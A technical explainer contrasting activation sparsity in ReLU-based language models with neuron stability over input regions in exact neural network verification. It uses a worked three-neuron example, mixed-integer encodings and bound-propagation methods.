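# Activation sparsity on typical inputs and ReLU neuron stability over an input region

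## ReLU neurons, input regions and the task of exact verification

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a function that many neural networks apply to the sums their neurons compute. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The zeros help researchers who want large models to run fast, because hardware can skip multiplications by zero. These researchers measure activation sparsity, the share of neurons that output zero on an input, usually averaged over a sample of typical inputs. Researchers who want to prove properties of a network look for stable neurons, whose sums stay on one side of zero for every input in some region. A proof about that region does not need to consider the positive and negative cases separately for a stable neuron.

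Activation sparsity and neuron stability concern the same neurons and the same function. Whether a network with many zero activations is easy to reason about depends on what a verifier has to do.

### A network of three neurons

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The sum is its pre-activation, written z. The neuron then applies an activation function to z, which for a ReLU neuron is max(0, z). This function has two linear pieces, or phases. In the active phase (z ≥ 0) the neuron outputs z, and in the inactive phase (z ≤ 0) it outputs 0. Both phases give the same output at z = 0, so the neuron can be labeled active or inactive there.

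An example in *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) needs only three such neurons. A and B read the two inputs x₁ and x₂, and C reads the outputs of A and B:

- z_A = x₁ − x₂
- z_B = x₁ + x₂
- z_C = max(0, z_A) + max(0, z_B) − 1

Let the output of C, y = max(0, z_C), be the output of the whole network. Four inputs then give the following values.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | z_A | z_B | z_C | Phases of A, B, C | y |
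|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.9) | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |

The network's activation pattern on that input is the list of phases, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. Three neurons have eight conceivable patterns, but only seven occur anywhere in the plane. When A and B are both inactive, z_C is −1, so C cannot be active.

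All inputs with the same pattern form a convex region with flat sides (*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph*, 2025). Inside that region, every neuron computes one fixed linear function of the input. Where all three neurons are active, y is 2x₁ − 1. Where only A is inactive, y is x₁ + x₂ − 1. The line where C changes phase bends wherever A or B changes phase, so in a deep network the boundaries of later neurons depend on which earlier neurons are active.

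Different activation patterns can also produce the same function. For example, whenever C is inactive, the output is 0 whether or not A and B are active. For this reason, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) distinguishes activation regions from linear regions, and shows that a network has at least as many activation regions as linear regions. Verifiers mostly work with phases, so activation patterns matter more here.

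### Why smooth activations are different

Many language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, chiefly GELU and SiLU. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) give Falcon and MPT as examples of models that use GELU, and Llama and PaLM as examples that use SiLU. They write the family as z·σ(βz), where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Setting β = 1 gives SiLU, β = 1.7 approximates GELU, and the curve approaches ReLU as β grows. At z = −1, ReLU outputs exactly 0, while SiLU outputs about −0.27.

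Relufication means replacing a pretrained model's smooth activations with ReLU and fine-tuning until the model recovers its performance. Mirzadeh and colleagues pursued it for speed, but ReLU is also useful for verification because its graph consists of two straight pieces.

A ReLU is linear on each side of 0, so a single binary choice, whether its pre-activation is positive or negative, describes it exactly. A smooth activation function has no linear piece over an interval where it curves, so no such choice can encode it exactly. A verifier can instead bound the curve between two straight lines and split the interval into shorter pieces, on which the lines fit more tightly. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, choose the split points that minimize the area between the lines. On a network with sine activations and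 four layers of 100 neurons, their method raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. Properties of smooth networks can therefore be proved, but some gap between the lines remains after every split, and a property that holds only by a small margin may need a great many splits.

Verifying a piecewise-linear network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but there is a procedure that always finishes with a correct answer. No procedure has been proved to do this for all networks that may use the sigmoid or the related tanh function. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that one exists if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists.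 It does if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory holds, a result that Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) derive by a new route in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. The conjecture was still unproven in November 2026, when D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) built on it in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*.

### The verification question

Verification means determining whether a network's output has a given property for every input in a set, called the input region. When the region is continuous, no finite amount of testing can establish that the property holds.

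The usual region is a small box around one known input. Given an image x⁰ and a radius ε, it contains every image x with

|xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ ball. Every pixel may move by up to ε, independently of the others. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a verifier also discards the part of the ball outside that range, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, do. For a classifier, which outputs one score per class, the property is that the score of the correct class c stays above all the others:

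min over i ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_i(x)) > 0 for every x in the region.

If an input in the region violates the property, it is a counterexample. In image classification, a counterexample is an adversarial example, a picture very close to the original that the network misclassifies.

A region can also be the whole input domain. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so the domain is [0,1]⁷⁸⁴. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, use this domain because they want to shrink a network without changing its output on any valid input. Analysing only a small ball around one digit would not guarantee that. The domain includes every grey-scale picture of that size, nearly all of which look like static.

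Other regions lie between these extremes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that includes boxes enclosing the numerical representations of reworded sentences, as well as control problems with two to six variables, where the property must hold over the entire bounded state space. A claim that a neuron is stable must specify the region, because the same neuron can be stable in a ball around one image and unstable in a ball around another.

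### Exact and incomplete verification

In the earlier example with three neurons, let the region be the square [0,1]². The task is to determine whether y ≤ 1 holds throughout it. B's pre-activation is never negative on this square, so its phase is fixed. A and C can each be active or inactive, which leaves four cases.

If C is inactive, y is 0 whether or not A is active. If A and C are both active, y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1 because x₁ is at most 1. If C is active and A is not, y = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is also at most 1, so the property holds in every case. If the property were y ≤ 0.9 instead, the input (1, 0) would be a counterexample, since it gives y = 1.

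The same reasoning works for networks of any size. Once every phase is fixed, each neuron outputs either its pre-activation or 0, so the whole network is a chain of linear functions and is itself linear. The conditions that keep the neurons in their phases are linear inequalities in the input, and so are the sides of the box. Finding the worst input for a linear property is therefore a linear program, which means maximising or minimising a linear function under linear inequalities. Efficient solvers exist for such problems, but the number of cases can reach 2ⁿ with n unsettled neurons. A solver represents the choice of phase for each of these neurons by a binary variable. Over the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.2, 0.5), by contrast, A and C stay inactive and B stays active, so there is only one case to solve.

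A method is exact, or complete, if it either proves the property for the whole region or finds a counterexample, given enough time. Its answer has to account for every case, but good solvers rule out large groups of cases together instead of checking them one by one.

An incomplete method replaces the set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. In the toy network, A outputs at most 1 and B at most 2 on the square, so such a method might bound z_C by 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1, because it combines the largest output of A, which requires x₂ = 0, with the largest output of B, which requires x₂ = 1. The method therefore returns "unknown", although the property is true. When such a bound is tight enough, it gives a valid proof. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes how current verifiers combine the two approaches.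 They compute a quick bound, and if it is inconclusive, they split the problem into smaller ones and bound each of those.

In practice, everyone runs exact verifiers with a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues observe that this makes an exact verifier behave like an incomplete one, except that it can settle more cases if given more time. Their verifier settled every test image for one MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1, finding adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and proving that the rest had none.

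Exact verification still fails on some questions about larger networks. For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 runs ended without an answer, including 14.33% of those on the worst of the six networks. These networks had already been trained to be provably robust, so they were not chosen for being impossible to verify.

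Even an exact answer may not hold for the deployed network, because many verification algorithms assume real-number arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues note that whether a point very close to the boundary of a property counts as a counterexample can depend on the numerical details of the run.

### Zero weights, zero activations and fixed phases

The words "sparse" and "stable" get attached to three different things, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

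Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are zero, and it is the same for every input. It helps verification by giving the solver smaller problems. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) started with an MNIST network for which an exact verifier could prove robustness on only 19% of the images they tried, even with an hour per image. After they trained with a penalty on large weights and removed the small ones, the verifier could prove robustness on 89.13% with two minutes per image. They treat neuron stability as a separate property and use a separate training method for it.

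Activation sparsity depends on the input. A ReLU neuron with no zero weights still outputs zero whenever its pre-activation is negative, and may output a large number on the next input. For fast inference, a zero output is often more convenient than a zero weight because it makes an entire row of the next weight matrix irrelevant, and hardware can skip a row more easily than scattered weights.

A neuron is stable or unstable only over a given input region. Stable neurons include those that are always active, which contribute no zeros. Serra and colleagues point out that proving stability is harder than refuting it, because a proof has to cover every input in the region, while a refutation needs only one input that activates the neuron and another that does not.

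The three counts differ in the toy network. None of its six weights is zero, two of its three neurons output zero at the input (0.2, 0.5), and one neuron, B, is stable over the square [0,1]², where it is always active.

Neuron stability can change even when the network's function stays the same. ReluSplitter, a tool that was the source of another benchmark in the 2026 competition, rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which formerly stable neurons are unstable. The rewritten network is harder to verify, even though the property to prove is the same.

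In large language models from the OPT family, which use ReLU, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that zero activations make about 95% of the rows in the next weight matrix unnecessary for an average token (a word or word fragment). Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need a case split, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it. If a verifier could treat the zeros as settled phases, a sparse model would therefore be far easier to verify than its size suggests. Does having 95% of activations at zero on each input mean that 95% of the neurons are settled for a verifier?

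## Activation sparsity: counting zeros on typical inputs

The 95% figure for the OPT models is the average percentage of zeros per token. It covers only one part of the network.

In each layer of a language model, a feed-forward block transforms the vector x that represents the current token. Its first matrix, the up-projection, turns x into the pre-activations of D neurons. The neurons apply their activation function, and a second matrix, the down-projection, turns their outputs h₁(x), …, h_D(x) back into a vector of the original size. The activation sparsity of the block on x is

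S(x) = (number of neurons i with hᵢ(x) = 0) / D.

*ProSparse* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a whole model by averaging S(x) over all layers and a large amount of input data. For the three-neuron network above, the share of zeros on the four inputs in the table is 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so the average sparsity on that sample is 1/3. The average could be different on other inputs.

Most recent models use a gated block, which has a third matrix. Neuron i has two pre-activations, gᵢ from the gate matrix and uᵢ from the up-projection. If the gate uses ReLU, the neuron outputs max(0, gᵢ) · uᵢ, which is zero whenever gᵢ is negative. When gᵢ is positive, the output is gᵢ · uᵢ, a product of two linear functions, so fixing the phase of the gate does not make the neuron linear.

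### What a zero saves

The down-projection multiplies each neuron's output by one row of weights and adds up the results. Suppose four neurons output (0, 2, 0, 0.5), and their rows are (3, 1), (1, −1), (2, 5) and (4, 2). The result is

2 · (1, −1) + 0.5 · (4, 2) = (4, −1).

The first and third rows have no effect, so the hardware can skip them. It then reads four weights and does four multiplications, instead of eight of each.

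Reading fewer weights usually matters more. When a model generates one token at a time, the processor spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that this transfer takes about 99.3% of the total time. Unlike the positions of pruned weights, the positions of zero activations change with each input, so software has to find them during the run, as *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) points out. When the hardware processes several tokens together, it can skip loading a neuron's row of weights only if the neuron is zero on all of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues call the share of such neurons aggregated sparsity.

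The fraction of computation saved across the whole model is much smaller than S(x). In OPT 6.7B, the down-projection accounts for about a third of the computation. When 97% of its inputs are zero, skipping them reduces the computation per token from 6.6 to 4.5 billion operations, a saving of 32%. The up-projection still has to run in full, because its results determine which neurons are zero.

In a gated block, the model can compute the gates first, then skip the rows of the other two matrices that correspond to zero gates. If 90% of the gates are zero, the block does the work of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 full matrix multiplications instead of 3.

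### Relufication in two stages

To test whether smooth activations were worth keeping, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model from scratch several times, each time on 100 billion tokens with a different activation function. The models performed about equally well, but those with functions closer to ReLU had more zeros. Retraining every existing model would have been too expensive, so they then looked for a way to convert pretrained ones.

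Stage 1 of their method replaces the GELU in Falcon, or the SiLU in Llama's gate, with ReLU. They then fine-tuned the model on 30 billion tokens of web text. Stage 2 adds more ReLUs after the normalization layers, which rescale the vectors that enter the attention and feed-forward blocks. This puts zeros into the inputs of other matrices as well. In Falcon, 56% of the up-projection's inputs became zero. Fine-tuning for stage 2 used 50 billion tokens. The two stages' token counts are 3% and 5% of the trillion tokens used in Llama's original training.

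| Model | Zeros in the down-projection's input | Billion operations per token | Mean accuracy on nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 6.6 | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B, stage 1 | 94% | 4.1 | 65.2% |
| Falcon 7B, stage 2 | 95% | 2.2 | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B, stage 1 | 62% | 4.8 | 67.1% |
| Llama 7B, stage 2 | 65% | 2.9 | 66.4% |

Both models lost about two points of accuracy over the two stages, but the loss was uneven. Falcon's score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 74.5% to 67.6%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the short fine-tuning is partly responsible and expect longer training to narrow the gap.

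Stage 2 nearly halves the remaining computation, but it might not help a verifier, because each ReLU it adds may need its own case split.

The fine-tuning in stage 1 barely changed the distribution of the pre-activations, so one can estimate a converted model's sparsity in advance by measuring the share of negative pre-activations in the original model. That share is large in Falcon and smaller in Llama. The small change in distribution also suggests that relufication mostly replaces outputs that were already small, since SiLU never goes below about −0.28 and GELU never below about −0.17.

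### Shifted ReLU

Many of Llama's pre-activations lie just above zero, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore tried moving the cutoff from zero to a constant b by using ReLU(x − b), which outputs zero whenever x is at most b. With b = 1, a pre-activation of 0.6 gives 0, and one of 3 gives 2.

They chose b from the distribution of pre-activations. In Llama, 95% of pre-activations fall below about 1, so setting b to that value makes 95% of the outputs zero. This works only if the distribution stays roughly the same during fine-tuning. They report that the shifted ReLU reached up to 90% sparsity, with accuracy similar to plain ReLU's.

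Later attempts gained much less from the shift. Song, Han and colleagues found 69.59% zeros in LLaMA2-7B with the shift, compared with 66.04% for plain ReLU. *Turbo Sparse* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists a shifted model at 71% and an unshifted one at 67%. Part of the difference is probably due to the size of the shift, because Song, Han and colleagues tuned b for accuracy and settled on 0.1, which removes far fewer positive values than 1 does. They also report that sparsity changed during training, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that it stayed flat. Sparsity was about a percentage point lower for both functions with 89 billion training tokens than with 35 billion.

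A verifier can treat a shifted ReLU as an ordinary ReLU neuron whose bias is lower by b. It still has two linear pieces that meet without a jump.

### Training for more zeros

Replacing the activation function produces zeros only where a model's pre-activations are already negative. To get more zeros, Song, Han and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss of λ times the sum of the absolute values of the neurons' outputs. The penalty pushes outputs toward zero, but introducing a large λ too suddenly can damage the model, so they raised λ gradually over several stages.

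Raising λ gradually worked better than keeping it constant. With λ constant at 0.1, LLaMA2-7B reached 88.62% sparsity and an average benchmark score of 36.34%. With a rising λ and the same number of training tokens, it reached 89.32% sparsity and a score of 38.46%, slightly above the original model's 37.96%.

Song, Xie and colleagues added a second ReLU instead. In their TurboSparse models, a neuron outputs max(0, gᵢ) · max(0, uᵢ), which is zero if either pre-activation is negative. After 150 billion tokens of further training, an average of 90% of neuron outputs were zero in a converted Mistral 7B. Its average benchmark score rose from 61.57% to 63.65%. This is weak evidence that the new activation is better, because the biggest gain was on a mathematics test and the extra training included mathematics problems.

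Models trained with ReLU and a penalty from the start can be sparser still. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer. Without a penalty, an average of 911 neurons per layer were active on a token, so about 84% were zero. With a mild penalty, fewer than 30 were active, so more than 99% were zero, and mean accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%. But the model processed its input only 18.8% faster, because the gate matrix and the attention layers still ran in full and graphics processors are very efficient at dense multiplication.

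Other approaches take less compute. *Stochastic activations* (2025) trains a model with SiLU and switches to ReLU only for the last 5–10% of training steps. A three-billion-parameter model trained this way ran 1.65 times as fast on a CPU at 90% sparsity. *SmallThinker* (2025) presents a family of models for personal devices that used ReLU gates from the start of training. Such models remain exceptions. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern language models typically have no activations that are exactly zero.

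Does sparsity keep increasing with more training? Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, studied this in models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For ReLU models, they fitted the share of active neurons after D training tokens with the formula

A(D) = A₀ + exp(k − cD^α),

where c and α are positive. The share falls as D grows and approaches the limit A₀. For SiLU models the formula was A₀ − c/D^α, so the share of active neurons rises with more training. The limit depended only weakly on the size of the model. Luo and colleagues then trained a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens, and report a sparsity of 93.52%.

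The 93.52% figure includes all neurons that contribute little to the block's output, even if their own output is not exactly zero. Luo and colleagues set the cutoff so that skipping all these neurons raises the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1%. In one of their smaller ReLU models, this method counted 61% fewer neurons as active than a method that treats only exact zeros as inactive. If the same ratio held for the larger model, about 83% of its neurons would output exactly zero.

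The same problem probably explains a disagreement about unconverted Llama models. Song, Xie and colleagues list Llama-2-7B at 40% sparsity, while Mirzadeh and colleagues list the first Llama 7B at 0%. SiLU almost never outputs an exact zero, so the 40% must include small nonzero values. The difference between an output of 0 and 0.001 may not matter for fast inference, but it matters for a verifier, because a ReLU neuron with even a small positive output is active.

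### Predicting zeros

Identifying which neurons will be zero before computing their pre-activations can save more work. Several systems therefore run a small predictor before each feed-forward block to estimate which neurons will be active, and the block computes only those.

Most predictors are small neural networks trained on recorded activations. *SVDP* (Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues, 2026) builds a predictor without training. It approximates the D × d gate matrix by a product AB of two thin matrices with inner dimension r. The predictor computes ABx, adds a constant to each entry, and predicts that a neuron is active if its resulting entry is positive.

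The example uses a converted LLaMA2-7B, with d = 4,096, D = 11,008 and r = 256. The full block needs 3dD multiplications, about 135 million. The predictor needs r(d + D), about 4 million. If it rules out half of the neurons, computing the gates for the other half takes about 23 million. Only 10% of all the neurons have active gates, so the other two matrices need about 9 million together. The total is about 35 million multiplications, 3.8 times fewer than the full block needs. The actual speedup for generating text was 1.64 times, and the average benchmark score changed from 38.92% to 38.78%.

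If a predictor marks a zero neuron as active, the block does some unnecessary computation but still gives the correct output. Marking an active neuron as zero loses that neuron's contribution. Serbin and colleagues choose the constants to limit these losses on a calibration sample of a few thousand tokens, weighting each neuron by how strongly it affects the output.

Such losses are common. For one version of their converted LLaMA2-7B, Song, Han and colleagues found that a trained predictor identified 93.46% of the active neurons, so it missed about one in fifteen. The damage can also depend heavily on the kind of text. When Serbin and colleagues tested predictors from an earlier system, Deja Vu, the model's score fell only from 75.42% to 75.21% on easy science questions, but from 17.68% to 2.44% on a code-writing test.

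A correct prediction determines a neuron's phase on one input, not over a region. A model that uses a predictor to run faster is also a different function from the original, because it may drop neurons that the original would have used. A proof about the original model therefore does not automatically apply to the faster version.

### Zeros from thresholds

Some methods keep the smooth activation functions and simply set small values to zero. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, present one called TEAL. It applies the following function to each entry x of the vectors that enter the model's weight matrices:

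s_t(x) = 0 if |x| ≤ t, and s_t(x) = x otherwise.

Liu and colleagues record activations on generic text and set the threshold t to the value that gives the desired share of zeros. The model needs no further training. For Llama-3-8B, perplexity rose from 5.87 to 6.21 at 40% sparsity, to 6.67 at 50% and to 9.06 at 65%. Across the models they tested, generation was up to 1.53 times as fast at 40% sparsity and up to 1.8 times at 50%.

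These zeros are not inactive phases of ReLU neurons. The two pieces of a ReLU meet at 0, whereas s_t has three pieces, with a jump at each boundary. If t = 0.5, raising an entry from 0.5 to 0.501 changes the output from 0 to 0.501.

TEAL can make a model faster to run but harder to verify. An exact encoding would have to model those jumps, and an entry that can reach all three pieces needs at least two binary variables. The encoding must also specify the output at exactly t and −t, which is awkward for a solver that allows small rounding errors. The threshold does not remove the SiLU functions elsewhere in the model, which have no exact piecewise-linear encoding.

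ReLU models can have such jumps too. In the last step of ProSparse, Song, Han and colleagues replace ReLU with a function that outputs x if x is at least 0.01 and zero otherwise. This raised the sparsity of LLaMA2-7B from 88.11% to 89.32%, so plain ReLU already produced nearly all of the zeros. But the replacement also added a small jump at 0.01 to every gate. A shifted ReLU avoids the jump because it subtracts b from the values it lets through.

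Other methods decide which values to keep by comparing neurons. For example, *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes *Q-Sparse* (2024) as keeping only the K largest activations. Whether a neuron's value becomes zero then depends on the other values in the layer, so bounds on that neuron alone may not be enough to determine this.

### What average sparsity leaves out

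Average sparsity depends on the inputs used to measure it. The final ProSparse version of LLaMA2-7B had 84.33% sparsity on Wikipedia text and 98.33% on a set of multiple-choice questions, so more than nine times as many neurons were active on the Wikipedia text.

The number of active neurons varies even more between single tokens. Cetin and colleagues found that the most active token in a layer often activated more than ten times as many neurons as the average token. Fragments of web addresses, such as "doi" and "nih", activated few neurons, while words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. The first tokens of a text activated far more neurons than later ones.

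Szatkowski and colleagues measured how many activations they could set to zero while keeping at least 99% of a model's performance. The number varied substantially between tasks, and they conclude that thresholds chosen on one dataset may not carry over to others.

All of these measurements use ordinary text or standard tests. An input region can contain vectors that no sentence would produce, so an average over sentences does not guarantee anything about them.

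S(x) also does not depend on which neurons are zero. Suppose a layer has four neurons and exactly one is active on each input. Its average sparsity is 75% whether the same neuron is active every time or the active neuron keeps changing.

S(x) also does not depend on the margin, which is the distance between a neuron's pre-activation and zero. Neurons with pre-activations of −10 and −0.001 both output zero, and each zero lets the computation skip one row of weights. But increasing both pre-activations by 0.002 would activate only the second neuron.

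## Neuron stability: one phase over a whole region, and the binary variables it removes

A neuron's margin describes a single input, but a verifier can skip the case split on that neuron only if it has proved that the pre-activation has the same sign on every input in the region.

### Stable and unstable neurons

Let X be the input region and z(x) the pre-activation of a neuron on the input x. The neuron is

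- stably active over X if z(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X,
- stably inactive over X if z(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X,
- unstable over X if z(x) is positive for some x in X and negative for others.

In the three-neuron network, z_A and z_C each range from −1 to 1 over the square [0,1]², and z_B ranges from 0 to 2. B is therefore stably active, and A and C are unstable.

Definitions of stability differ on whether the pre-activation can be zero. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn et al., 2025) requires it to be strictly positive or strictly negative, which would exclude B because z_B is 0 at the corner (0, 0). A verifier can still safely count B as stable, since both phases give the same output at zero.

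### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron has pre-activation z, output y, and pre-activation bounds l and u, so that l ≤ z ≤ u over the whole region. If l is negative and u is positive, Tjeng and colleagues describe the neuron with a binary variable a and four inequalities:

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

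For a neuron with z between −3 and 5, these become

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ 5a, y ≤ z + 3(1 − a).

If a = 0, the third inequality gives y ≤ 0, so y must be 0. Because y ≥ z, this is possible only when z ≤ 0. The fourth inequality, y ≤ z + 3, has no effect here, since z is never below −3. If a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z, so y must equal z, which is possible only when z ≥ 0. The only feasible values are therefore a = 1 and y = 2 when z = 2, and a = 0 and y = 0 when z = −1.

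Solvers usually begin with an easier problem, called a relaxation, in which a can be any number between 0 and 1. The output y can then be as large as

u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is a straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). In the example this is 5(z + 3)/8. At z = 0 the relaxation allows any y from 0 to 1.875, although the neuron really outputs 0. With the looser bounds −10 and 10, it would allow any y up to 5. Tight bounds are therefore useful even when they leave a neuron unstable.

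If u ≤ 0, the encoding reduces to y = 0, and if l ≥ 0, it reduces to y = z. Neither case needs a binary variable. The four inequalities would give the same result. For example, if z lies between 1 and 5, choosing a = 0 would require both y ≤ z − 1 and y ≥ z, which is impossible, so a must be 1.

A stably inactive neuron can be removed from the problem along with its outgoing weights. A stably active neuron passes a linear function of its inputs to the next layer. Plate and colleagues note that when every neuron in a layer is stable, one can remove the layer and merge its weights into the next layer by matrix multiplication.

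### Why 2^U is a worst case

If U neurons are unstable over a region, at most 2^U activation patterns can occur there. Each neuron that turns out to be stable halves this limit.

The number of patterns that actually occur can be much smaller. For example, ten neurons might read a single input x between 0 and 1, with neuron i having the pre-activation x − i/11. All ten are unstable, so 1,024 patterns are conceivable. But as x rises from 0 to 1, the neurons become active one after another, so only 11 patterns occur.

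Solvers also don't have to examine every pattern that occurs. When its first bound is too loose, a branch-and-bound solver picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. The chosen neuron is linear in each, so the bounds get tighter. The solver discards a subproblem, along with all the patterns it contains, once its bound is good enough.

The property y ≤ 1 in the three-neuron network shows how this works. A's pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, so the relaxation allows A to output up to (z_A + 1)/2. B is stably active and outputs exactly x₁ + x₂. Together they give

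z_C ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5 ≤ 1.5,

which does not prove the property. After a split on A, z_C is in each subproblem one of the two linear functions from the earlier proof, and neither exceeds 1. C is also unstable, but the solver never has to split on it.

In real networks, a solver can examine far fewer subproblems than there are possible activation patterns. The MNIST classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image at ε = 0.1 has 4,804 ReLUs. On average, they could not prove 121 of the neurons stable, which allows about 3 × 10³⁶ patterns. The solver examined an average of 1.91 subproblems per image, and at most 1,387. It did not have to branch for over 95% of the images.

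The number of unstable neurons still matters. A second classifier with the same architecture but different training had 546 neurons that could not be proved stable, and it took an average of 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 seconds for the first. Part of this gap may arise because the verifier could rule out an average of 6.6 digits in advance for the faster network but only 3.1 for the slower one. Xiao and colleagues also found that some problems took a long time despite having few binary variables.

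Solvers can also reuse results from finished subproblems. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, describe a solver that has proved the property for all inputs on which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so the solver can add the inequality a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1 to the remaining subproblems. An inequality about k neurons excludes 2^(U−k) of the 2^U conceivable patterns, so inequalities about fewer neurons are stronger. The solver therefore checks whether the proof still works without some of the phase choices that led to it. If the proof needs only one, any counterexample must have that neuron in the opposite phase, so the solver can fix the neuron in that phase even though it is unstable over the region.

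Stable neurons help other kinds of exact verifier in the same way. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. They guess the phase of one neuron after another, check whether the guesses are compatible with the network and the property, and record any combination that is not. They don't need to guess for a stable neuron because its phase is fixed over the region. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, note that mixed-integer, branch-and-bound and SMT verifiers have all used one binary choice for each unstable neuron.

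### How verifiers prove that a neuron is stable

To classify a neuron exactly, a verifier would have to find the smallest and largest values of its pre-activation over the region. For a neuron in a deep layer, this is as hard as verification itself. Verifiers therefore compute bounds l and u that always contain the true range but may be wider than it.

Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. To get the upper bound of a pre-activation, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper bound of the corresponding input and each negative weight by the lower bound, then adds the products and the bias. To get the lower bound, it swaps the two input bounds. The earlier upper bound of 2 for C came from this method.

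When the region is a box, interval arithmetic is exact for the first layer because each input can vary independently. In later layers, it ignores the dependence between a neuron's inputs. The width of a neuron's interval is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight. If every neuron has ten incoming weights of size 0.5, and the intervals stay above zero so that ReLU does not shorten them, the width grows by a factor of 5 per layer and 625 over four layers. Plate and colleagues observe that the bounds typically grow exponentially with depth.

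Linear relaxations are tighter. One option is to solve two linear programs per neuron, using the relaxed encoding for all the unstable neurons before it. Another, called linear bound propagation, is faster and looks for two linear functions of the network's input that enclose the neuron's pre-activation. Over a box with center x⁰ and radius ε, a linear function a·x + c has the minimum

a·x⁰ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|),

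and the maximum has a plus sign before ε. The upper bound for C above is an example. The linear function is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5, the center is (0.5, 0.5) and the radius is 0.5, so the maximum is 0.5 + 0.5 · 2 = 1.5. This lies between the interval bound of 2 and the true maximum of 1.

Tjeng and colleagues combine fast and slow methods of computing bounds in a procedure they call progressive tightening. They start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for the neurons it does not prove stable, because a tighter bound on a stable neuron would not simplify the encoding any further. On the classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, this reduced the average time for computing bounds from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds per image.

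### Stable in fact, but not proved stable

A neuron can be stable without a verifier being able to prove it. Let x lie between 0 and 1, let two neurons both compute h = ReLU(x), and let a third neuron subtract one copy from the other:

z = h − h − 0.5.

The value of z is always −0.5, so the third neuron is stably inactive. But interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent numbers between 0 and 1, so it gives z a lower bound of 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Since these bounds have different signs, a verifier that used only interval arithmetic would introduce an unnecessary binary variable for this neuron.

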